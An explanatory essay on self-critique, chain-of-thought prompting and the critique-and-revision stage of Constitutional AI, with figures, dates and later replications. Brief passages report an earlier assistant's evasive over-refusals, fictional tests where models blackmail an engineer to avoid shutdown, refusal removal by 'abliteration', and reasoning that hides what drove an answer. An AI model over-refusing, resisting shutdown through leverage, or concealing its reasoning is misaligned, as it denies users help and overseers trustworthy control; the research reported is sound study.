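# Self-critique and self-correction in language models around 2022, and what Constitutional AI took from them

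## What the 2022 methods had in common, and the order in which they appeared

In language model research, self-correction means any procedure in which a model changes its own answer to improve it. The idea took shape between 2021 and early 2023, when groups at universities, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got models to write out their reasoning, comment on their own drafts, or produce a second draft. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) made such a loop part of training. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a short written instruction, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewrites. This critique-and-revision stage comes before a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The written instructions are called principles, and together they make up the constitution.

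Several of the best-known methods appeared before Constitutional AI, but two appeared after it. *Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) followed 95 days later and *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) 105 days later, so neither can have shaped the method that Anthropic published. They are easy to mistake for forerunners because their loops look much like Anthropic's. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, cites Constitutional AI and Self-Refine side by side in the first sentence of its introduction.

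### Changing the input and changing the model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions on a very large body of text. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Whatever a model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a line of arithmetic or a criticism of a first draft can change the words that follow. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, gave a reason this might help with hard problems. A model of the usual design does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however difficult the question. If it writes intermediate steps first, it does more computation in total and can look back at partial results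 instead of holding them all internally.

Developers can influence what a model writes without changing its parameters by putting a few worked examples in the input before the real question. This is called few-shot prompting, and its effect ends when the examples are removed. Finetuning is further training on chosen examples. It changes the parameters, so its effect lasts even when the input contains no examples.

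Nye and colleagues tried both prompting and finetuning on the same task, predicting the output of short synthetic computer programs. With three worked examples in the input, a model of about 137 billion parameters got 11% of the 200 test programs right. After finetuning on 400 programs, it got 20%. When the model wrote out the program's execution line by line before giving the result, the scores rose to 26.5% with prompting and 41.5% with finetuning. (The 26.5% depends on lenient marking, because the prompted model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name. Strict marking would have put the score near zero.) Whether a model writes out its steps is therefore a separate choice from whether developers prompt or retrain it, and the methods of 2022 combine the two choices in different ways.

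Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the model, but it uses people's preferences instead of example answers to imitate. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, on those choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards answers that score well. This takes a lot of human judgement. Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness alone. Each comparison also provides relatively little information, because it records which answer someone preferred but not why.

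A comment in ordinary language can supply the reason, which is a large part of its appeal. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) also worried that training on human feedback works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. On some tasks they can't, or can only at great expense. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems point out flaws to the people judging the answers.

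Anthropic's critique-and-revision stage uses all of these techniques. A model already trained with RLHF to be helpful wrote the answers, critiques and revisions, with few-shot examples in its prompt. Anthropic then finetuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

### An answer, a critique and a revision

In an invented example, someone asks a model how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night, and the model answers that they should throw gravel over the fence whenever the noise starts. A program then adds an instruction to the text to identify anything harmful in that answer. The model writes a critique, which is that gravel could injure the dog and that the owner may not know it barks. The program adds a second instruction to rewrite the answer to address these points, and the model writes a revision, which is to tell the owner which nights were bad and, if that fails, to ask the local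 council about noise rules.

The model wrote the critique itself, without being told that its first answer was poor. The only human contribution after the question was the standing instruction to look for harm, which would also work for thousands of other questions.

Saunders and colleagues set out the tasks in a notation that makes the differences exact. Let Q be the question, A the answer, C the critique and A′ the new answer:

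- Critique: (Q, A) → C
- Revision with a critique: (Q, A, C) → A′
- Direct revision: (Q, A) → A′

In a direct revision, the model replaces the gravel advice with better advice without writing a critique first. Researchers compare the last two lines to find out whether the critique improves the answer. If direct revisions are just as good, the critique has not improved the answer, though it may still be useful to a human reader. Saunders and colleagues ran that comparison on summaries, and Bai and colleagues ran it on harmful answers.

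A critique can come from the model that wrote the answer, in which case it is a self-critique, or from a person or a different model. It can also draw on a program's test results or a web search. Kamoi and colleagues treat the source of the feedback as one of the main differences between systems, because a failed test, for example, gives a model information it did not have when it wrote the code. Intrinsic self-correction uses no outside feedback. Oracle feedback, at the other extreme, uses the known correct answer to tell the model whether it was right. Kamoi and colleagues class experiments that rely on oracle feedback as unrealistic, since a person who already had the correct answer would not need to ask the model.

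### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Some methods had the model write out its reasoning before answering. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) gave this practice its usual name, and the related "scratchpad" method of Nye and colleagues is slightly older. Neither includes a step in which the model reviews a finished answer. A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the scratchpad as a workspace that keeps earlier results available for later steps, and notes that nothing in it checks the move from one step to the next. An early error can therefore carry through to the final answer.

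**Training on one's own filtered answers.** *STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) had a model write reasoning for many questions with known answers, finetuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed, the method gave it the right answer and had it try again to write reasoning that led there. Neither a person nor a model writes down what was wrong with a failed attempt. The method only checks the final answer against an answer key. Arithmetic problems have answer keys, but there is none for whether a reply about a barking dog is harmful, which is one reason the method would not have carried over directly to Anthropic's problem. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline for repeated training, also associates filtering by correctness with poorer calibration, meaning a worse match between how confident a model is and how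 often it is right.

Criticising an answer produces a comment and leaves the answer unchanged. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented the work of Saunders and colleagues as a way to help human evaluators, who would read the critiques and make up their own minds. A model can also criticise an answer badly and still revise it well. Bai and colleagues found that their model's critiques were often inaccurate, even though the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

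Revising means trying to improve an existing answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer et al., 2022) used human-written feedback to do this. In best-of-N, by contrast, a developer samples N answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest, without rewriting any of them. Kamoi and colleagues exclude such generate-and-rank methods from their definition of self-correction.

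The oldest work in the group, *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), does not fit neatly under any of the four headings. It tested whether written ethical advice could change how a question-answering model responded when social stereotypes were involved. The advice stated principles of ethics and equity suited to the context, so it resembles one of Anthropic's principles more than a critique.

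In Constitutional AI's first stage, a model criticizes and revises its own answers, then is trained on the revisions. Bai and colleagues had no equivalent of the answer key STaR used to select training data, and they trained on the revisions from every round. The model revises bad answers instead of discarding them as STaR did.

Kamoi and colleagues count as self-correction only the changes that a model makes while it is answering. Anthropic's loop fits that description while it is producing the training data, but the final model does not need to run the loop. It has learned from the finished revisions and can give an answer of that kind at the first attempt.

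### The dates

The table gives the date each paper first appeared on arXiv, the public server where AI researchers usually post their work. It gives only the month where the exact day is uncertain.

| First submitted | Method | Source | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2021 | Ethical-Advice Taker | Zhao and colleagues | Answers with written ethical advice in its input |
| Late 2021 | Scratchpads | Nye and colleagues | Reasons before answering |
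| 28 January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | Wei and colleagues | Reasons before answering |
| March 2022 | STaR | Zelikman and colleagues | Trains on its own reasoning, filtered by correctness |
| 29 April 2022 | Training with language feedback | Scheurer and colleagues | Revises from people's feedback, then trains on revisions |
| June 2022 | Self-critiquing models | Saunders and colleagues | Criticises and revises |
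| 15 December 2022 | Constitutional AI, first stage | Bai and colleagues | Criticises and revises, then trains on the revisions |
| 20 March 2023 | Reflexion | Shinn and colleagues | Reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, with no retraining |
| 30 March 2023 | Self-Refine | Madaan and colleagues | Criticises and revises, with no retraining |

First submission dates are the ones to use because authors often replace their papers, and the server shows the newest version by default, as its help page *Submission Version Availability* explains. The chain-of-thought paper went through six versions. The last, dated 10 January 2023, appeared nearly four weeks after Constitutional AI, but the first appeared more than ten months before it. Scheurer and colleagues posted their first version in April 2022 and their fourth in November, less than a month before Anthropic's paper. Reflexion was still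 being revised in October 2023.

Six of the methods were public before Constitutional AI, so they could have influenced it, but the dates don't establish that they did. Groups that work with similar models on similar problems can arrive at the same idea separately, and the dates show when papers came out, not when the work began. OpenAI's paper on self-critiquing models came out only six months before Anthropic's, so the two projects may well have overlapped. Citations help, but they show only that the writers knew of a work by the time they wrote up their own. STaR is a reason not to read too much into the order of the table. It came out about nine months before Constitutional AI and also trained a model on its own output, yet Bai and colleagues don't cite it.

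## Constitutional AI's critique-and-revision stage (December 2022)

Anthropic designed the stage partly to fix a fault in an earlier assistant, which it had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. That assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and once a user had raised something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the crowdworkers who compared its answers, because they had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted an assistant that would decline such requests and explain its objections, and they wanted to train it without asking people to label answers as harmful.

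### The loop

The model that writes the answers was trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, and it follows instructions well, even harmful ones. The loop depends on this both to produce harmful first answers and to get the model to criticise and rewrite them.

The harmful requests come from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. In the main example in *Constitutional AI*, someone wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model readily recommends a made-up app. A critique request then prompts the model to identify specific ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. A revision request prompts it to rewrite the answer without any such content, and in the new version it strongly advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

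The program that runs the loop then drops the first answer and the critique, and pairs the revision with the original question. The result has the same form as any other question and answer, so it can go through the loop again or serve as a training example.

Each principle pairs a critique request with a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. Many overlap, covering harm in general with slightly different wording. Others are narrower. One covers misogyny, another help with crime, another content unsuitable for young children, and another whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The program runs four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each round.

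With instructions alone, the model sometimes wrote a critique when prompted for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues therefore added few-shot examples of critiques and revisions, all in the same format. Their appendix prints five. In one, a user wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. In another, a user plans to set fire to the boss's car and the assistant has already advised against it, so the critique is favorable and the revision repeats the answer word for word, which shows the model that it may leave a good answer unchanged. The only example that isn't about harm concerns general relativity, and its critique identifies statements made with too much or too little confidence. The critique in the house-fire example states that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".

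A longer example follows one request, for advice on shoplifting from a grocery store, through all four rounds. The first answer recommends going at busy times and taking small items. The first critique is that this is practical help with a crime. The first revision, which makes most of the improvement, advises against stealing and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique calls the answer perfect, and the second revision changes a few words.

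In the third round, the critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although it already does. The revision is sterner and ends with a request that the user not commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the program had drawn the principle about children, and the fourth revision removes it. Because each round follows whichever principle is drawn, a later round can undo what an earlier one added, and the last revision is not necessarily the best.

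### The training data

After the loop, the researchers finetuned a model on the revisions, but they describe this step inconsistently. According to the abstract, they finetuned the original model, while according to the introduction and the method section, they finetuned a pretrained model. The introduction also mentions only the final revisions, whereas the method section includes the revisions from every round. The method section is probably the one to follow, because it is more detailed and fits a series of models that the researchers trained on revisions "up to and including" the first, second, third or fourth.

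A pretrained model has not been trained as an assistant, and finetuning it only on replies to harmful requests might teach it little besides objecting. Bai and colleagues therefore added the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, to preserve as much helpfulness as they could.

| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Answers used per prompt | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests written by people | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 |
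| Harmful requests written by a model | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 |
| Ordinary requests written by people | 135,296 | 2 helpful answers | 270,592 |
| Total | 318,127 | | 1,001,916 |

There were 182,831 harmful requests. People wrote fewer than a quarter of them, and a pretrained model produced the rest after seeing a few examples. Four revised answers to each request made 731,324 answers, or about 73% of the training answers. Training consisted of a single pass through the data, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) half that used in pretraining.

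No one labelled answers as harmful or harmless for this dataset, because the method was designed to avoid such labels. But people did supply the principles, the worked examples, tens of thousands of hostile prompts, and the comparisons used to make the first model helpful. The method has no step for filtering out bad revisions, which later caused problems for a researcher working with a much smaller model.

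### Preparing for reinforcement learning

Anthropic intended the finetuned model as a starting point for a second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already produces some of the time, so if a model almost never gives a thoughtful refusal, training has to continue until it happens to produce some. According to Bai and colleagues, the main purpose of the first stage was to shift the model's typical answers in advance, so that the second stage would need less of this exploration and less training overall.

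In the second stage, the finetuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. The researchers train a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

Every second-stage run started from the model that the first stage produced, so the experiments do not directly measure how much exploration or training time the first stage saved. Measuring that would require a run that skipped the first stage.

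### How the revisions and the finetuned model scored

Before any finetuning, Bai and colleagues used 52-billion-parameter preference models to score the first answers to red-teaming prompts and each of the four revisions. These preference models had learned only from human comparisons, not from the AI feedback that the method relies on. Harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell with every revision. Scores from a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons rose.

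Harmlessness scores rose steadily with each revision, but when the researchers read the answers themselves, the benefit of revisions after the first was less obvious. They also warn that preference model scores become less reliable at high values, where the later revisions fall. The shoplifting example suggests one way both findings could hold, since a preference model may give a sterner refusal a higher score even when the earlier refusal was already harmless. The evidence that a first revision helps is much stronger than the evidence that a fourth does.

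The number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. The researchers kept all 16 because they expected varied principles to produce varied answers, which would help exploration in the second stage. In a figure caption, they report that more principles did increase diversity, but in the main text they say they only expected this and had not studied it quantitatively.

To evaluate the finetuned model, crowdworkers held written conversations in which they saw replies from two different models at each turn and chose the more helpful or more harmless one. The researchers gathered 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 saved versions of their models. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful.

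The critique-and-revision model was more helpful and more harmless than the plain pretrained model, but less helpful than both RLHF models. It was more harmless than the RLHF model trained for helpfulness alone, and less harmless than the one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm.

Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. They suspect this lowered the score of the RLHF model trained on human judgements of harm, because that model had learned to evade. It still scored higher than the model from the critique-and-revision stage, so this stage did not replace human harm labels by itself. Crowdworkers rated the models that had also been through the second stage as significantly more harmless than both RLHF models.

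### Critique against direct revision

Revising a response directly, without writing a critique first, would take less computation. Bai and colleagues compared the two methods using models of several sizes, and scored all the revisions for harmlessness with the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. Revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher than direct revisions when the models were small, but about the same when they were large.

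The paper describes the effect of critiques on harmlessness in three different ways. In the discussion of the experiment, critiques make no noticeable difference for large models. In the graph's caption, they always help slightly. In the list of contributions near the start, they improve harmlessness, with no mention of model size. The discussion's narrower wording is safer because the large models were the ones that mattered for the rest of the work.

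Even the 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The wording of the requests may partly explain this. The usual revision request already lists what to remove (anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal), so a capable model can follow it without the critique. The critique requests may also invite exaggeration. Several presuppose that the answer is harmful, and one calls for the strongest argument that it was, which fits poorly when the previous round has already fixed the answer.

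The researchers still kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms. Their own finding weakens the first reason, since a wrong critique followed by a good revision is a poor guide to why the answer changed. The second reason is plausible, but the experiment used a general harmlessness score and could not isolate subtle cases. The experiment also scored only the revisions, not models finetuned on them. All the later models in the paper learned from revisions that followed a critique, so the paper doesn't show whether finetuning on revisions written without one would have produced an equally good model.

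### Replications on small open models

Anthropic's main models had 52 billion parameters and were not available to outsiders. Since 2025, other researchers have tried the procedure on publicly downloadable models, mostly much smaller ones, and each has changed it in some way.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested a single round of critique and revision on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without finetuning. Because the models already had safety training, the researchers first applied "abliteration", which suppresses refusals by removing one direction from a model's internal activity. They then gave each model 90 harmful requests, in six categories, from HarmBench, a standard test set.

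The two models built on Meta's Llama improved most. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before it answers, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved much less, usually because their critiques identified no problem. Some critiques suggested ways to make the harmful answer more effective. The other Llama model, Llama 3.1, tended to fail at the revision step. Its critiques often identified the problem, but its revisions added warnings and left the dangerous content in place.

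These results suggest that an accurate critique matters more for small models, which agrees with Anthropic's finding. However, the comparison between model families is weaker than it looks, because abliteration barely affected the general abilities of the Llama models but damaged the other two. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen2.5 dropped from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its poor critiques may therefore reflect this damage rather than its original design.

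In Chacón Menke and Tan's tests, the same model could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so a model can do well when given the options and still miss the harm when it has to write a critique from scratch. To show that AI feedback was feasible, Bai and colleagues had tested whether models could choose the better of two answers, and on an earlier set of 221 such pairs the models got well over 90% right. That result is good evidence for the second stage of Constitutional AI, where the model chooses between answers, but weaker evidence for the first, where it must write critiques.

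Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both stages of Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang first finetuned the model to follow instructions, then had it criticise and revise its answers to harmful questions from Anthropic's published data, and finetuned it on about 10,000 of the final revisions. In the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer from each pair, and Zhang used a simpler training method instead of reinforcement learning with a separate preference model.

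The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell by 9.8%, with most of the loss in the second turn. Both results reflect the whole procedure, including judgements from a much stronger outside model, so they can't be attributed to critique and revision alone. Zhang's account of the first stage doesn't mention any ordinary helpful answers in the finetuning data. If there were none, that could explain some of the lost helpfulness, since Anthropic had included more than 250,000 of them to prevent such a loss.

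At the end of an answer, the finished model would wish the user a great day, invite further questions, and repeat itself over and over. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. Because finetuning copies flaws in the revisions, Zhang recommends cleaning them first, perhaps with another model. Zhang also suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but one small model is weak evidence for this, particularly since better filtering might have prevented the problem.

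Two studies from 2026 examined what the principles contribute. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deriving a constitution from people's opinions, using critique, revision and finetuning to train a version of a small open Mistral model on each. The two versions scored almost the same on standard tests of reasoning and bias, but one put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination in its answers. Anthropic had likewise found that the number of principles hardly affected harmlessness scores. Broad scores may be too coarse to show the effect of a particular principle.

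*Statutory AI* (2026), a study of whether models' answers respect the law, found that more specific guidance did make a measurable difference. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision in the manner of Constitutional AI, with no worked examples and no finetuning. This reduced vulnerability, their measure of how often answers failed, by at least 42 percentage points. Giving the model relevant articles of law reduced it by at least 52 points. The version with legal articles was also roughly 1.5 to 4.5 times more likely to succeed in cases where the general approach had failed. The judges were language models, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution, but both judges favoured the version with the legal articles. The revisions may have improved because the articles gave the model material that a general request to look for harm does not.

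### Use at Anthropic since 2022

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, but the January 2026 version is a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, rather than a list of separate principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced this version, Anthropic says it has used Constitutional AI on Claude models since 2023 and that the approach has "evolved significantly" in that time. Claude now uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data, including answers in line with its values and rankings of possible answers. The post does not mention critique and revision. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also do not describe such a loop where they say, in *Claude's Constitution*, that the document plays a crucial role in training.

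In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, a *Fortune* article, Nolan (2026) wrote that the AI criticises and revises its own responses during training. This was the reporter's description, not a quotation from Anthropic, and it may restate the 2022 method. In June 2024 Anthropic explained how it trained Claude's character. In the passage that Willison (2024) quoted, Claude ranks its own responses to train a preference model, much as in the second stage of Constitutional AI.

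*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest process to the original critique-and-revision loop in Anthropic's recent publications. The researchers wanted to stop models from taking drastic actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. One remedy was a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each answer with an added instruction steering it towards the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

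The researchers tested the rewriting step by leaving it out. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% for models trained on the original drafts. This is more direct evidence for revision than the 2022 work offered, because the researchers measured the trained model's behavior and not only the quality scores of the revised text. It does not show that a written critique is needed, since they removed the whole rewriting step rather than the critique alone.

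Kutasov and colleagues did ask for something like a critique when producing another kind of training data, documents about the constitution. Their prompt has Claude list the problems it finds in a draft and then write an improved version, or copy the draft unchanged if it is already good. The critique comes before the revision, as in 2022, but much of the rest is different. The drafts are not meant to be harmful, the model works from the constitution itself instead of a one-line request drawn at random, and there is one rewrite instead of four.

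Anthropic has applied the techniques in that study to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so rewriting drafts against a constitution appears to be part of its current practice. But Kutasov and colleagues do not present this as a continuation of the 2022 loop, and none of these publications states whether Anthropic still uses that loop.

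## Chain-of-thought prompting (2021 to 2022)

About a year before Constitutional AI, researchers at Google and MIT had models write intermediate text before answering, to help the models do arithmetic correctly. A critique in Anthropic's loop is also intermediate text, which a model writes before producing a better answer.

### Scratchpads

In 2021, large language models could write short working programs but were poor at arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits when given only a few examples. Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of addition as schoolchildren do. For 29 + 57, a training example records that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0, before giving the answer, 86. The researchers called the space for these steps a scratchpad.

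"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) finetuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems, with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models trained to write out intermediate steps in a scratchpad learned to add, but models trained only on the answers did not, even at the largest size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size.

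The method needed many training examples, though. When the researchers switched from synthetic to human-written programs and trained on only 374 tasks, the scratchpad model predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly. The scratchpad model improved significantly after they added programs it had generated to its training data. The researchers also had to design the format of the steps by hand for addition and polynomials, which would be laborious to repeat for every new task.

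### Worked examples with the reasoning written out

Wei and colleagues skipped the training. Writing out good reasoning for thousands of training questions is expensive, so they wrote it for eight questions and put those examples in the prompt. Each example had a question, a chain of thought in ordinary sentences, and an answer. They used the same eight examples for four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. About two months later, STaR had a model generate this kind of reasoning itself.

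"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) compares two prompts that ask how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. Both prompts begin with a solved example about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. In the standard prompt, the example gives only the answer, 11, and the model answers the apple question with 27. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the example also explains that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then works through the apple question in the same way. It writes that 23 − 20 = 3, which leaves only one easy addition, 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the right answer.

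The main experiment covered several families of models, including GPT-3 (presumably in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters) and Google's LaMDA (in five sizes from 422 million to 137 billion). The largest model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems that take several steps, PaLM solved 17.9% with standard examples and 56.9% with chains of thought. The previous best, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model finetuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

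Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting did not help until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. Most models below 10 billion did worse than with standard examples, because they wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. Even large models gained little or did worse on problems that needed a single operation. The size threshold applies to models that had no special training in reasoning. By contrast, the DeepSeek-R1 model that Chacón Menke and Tan tested reasons at length with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

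Nye and colleagues had suggested that reasoning steps help by giving the model more computation before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required. Scores were about the same as with standard prompting. This counts against the idea that extra computation is enough by itself, although a short row of dots allows less computation than a paragraph of reasoning, and nobody had trained the models to use dots. Writing only the equation helped with one- and two-step problems but not much with GSM8K. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help, so the benefit depends on the model having the steps in its context when it answers.

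### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. A program then added that reasoning to the input with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final answer in a form the program could mark.

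The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved with each kind of prompt. Text-davinci-002 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples without reasoning | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 48.7 | 56.9 |

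The one sentence improved accuracy far more than eight examples without reasoning did, though examples with reasoning still worked best. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the sentence lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, although Kojima and colleagues found much of the model's reasoning sensible.

### Why this is not self-correction

Wei and colleagues printed another problem about how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6, and answered 8. The larger model avoided the mistake rather than correcting it. The smaller model's context included its bad multiplication when it gave its answer, but the prompt did not instruct it to check whether the multiplication made sense.

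A review might have caught many such errors. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers to GSM8K and judged 46% of the chains of thought to be almost right, spoiled by an error such as a miscalculation or one missing step. They raised scores on most tasks by having a Python program redo the arithmetic in the model's equations, but that correction came from outside the model. The second prompt that Kojima and colleagues used returns the model's own reasoning to it, somewhat like a review, but asks only for the final answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* notes a related limit, that neither scratchpads nor chains of thought keep alternative solutions available, so a model that has started on one solution has no other to compare it with.

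In later models, a chain of thought can itself include self-correction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in reasoning models' output by function, and one category consists of sentences that recheck what the model has just written. These often begin with "Wait" or "Hold on". The examples in the 2022 prompts went from question to answer without any rechecking, so the models had none to copy.

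### Where Constitutional AI used it

Constitutional AI explicitly uses chain-of-thought prompting in its second stage, where a model chooses between two answers to a harmful request. In the basic version, the model writes no reasoning. The prompt labels the answers A and B and ends with "The answer is:", and the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters become the training labels for the preference model.

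Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the model reasons first. They used the helpful RLHF model, because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained one, and began its reply with Kojima and colleagues' sentence, "Let's think step by step." They also gave it several handwritten comparisons that included the reasoning, as Wei and colleagues had done.

The chain-of-thought reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the model then assigned that answer a probability near 100%, and the probability no longer measured how clear the case was. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Constitutional AI therefore forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, so that a 98% preference for answer A became 60%. This preserved the model's choice but removed almost all information about its confidence.

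The larger models were significantly better at picking the right answer on 438 test comparisons when they reasoned first. In crowdworkers' ratings, the assistant trained with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without it.

The connection is looser in the first stage, where no prompt tells the model to think step by step. But Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that both stages can use "chain-of-thought style reasoning", and their hope that critiques would aid transparency treats a critique as reasoning of this kind. The comparison has some merit, since the model writes a critique before the revision, just as it would write a chain of thought before an answer. Unlike a chain of thought, which works on the question, a critique is about an answer that already exists.

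Another difference is that chains of thought helped only large models, while critiques mainly helped small ones. This may be because removing harmful content from an answer is a simple task for a large model, more like the one-step sums than like GSM8K. Whatever the reason, the success of chain-of-thought prompting in arithmetic is poor evidence that critiques helped in a similar way.

### Whether the reasoning shows what drives the answer

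Bai and colleagues hoped that written reasoning would make the model's decisions explicit during training. Wei and colleagues had been more guarded, describing a chain of thought as showing how a model might have reached its answer but leaving open what computation produced it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer, which is separate from whether the reasoning is correct. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers and found correct reasoning in 48, but that doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the answers.

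In a common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, find the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports much more disclosure, from 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%, so the reasoning mentioned it in roughly 88%. The difference between the two studies suggests that results depend heavily on the models, the hints and what the researchers count as disclosure.

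The visible answers did far worse than the reasoning. This matters when Anthropic's assistant explains why it is declining a request, because the explanation is part of the visible answer. It may be useful to the reader and still omit what led the assistant to decline.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with an argument for each. The study also found reasoning that contained no false explanation but left out important parts of the decision.

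*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a problem is hard enough that the model needs to reason to get the answer. When the model doesn't need to, the text can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. Both cases probably occurred in Anthropic's comparisons. Models could often pick the less harmful answer without writing anything, but the larger ones did so more accurately after reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that improvements in reasoning performance did not imply greater transparency, and that any gains in transparency depended strongly on the training data.

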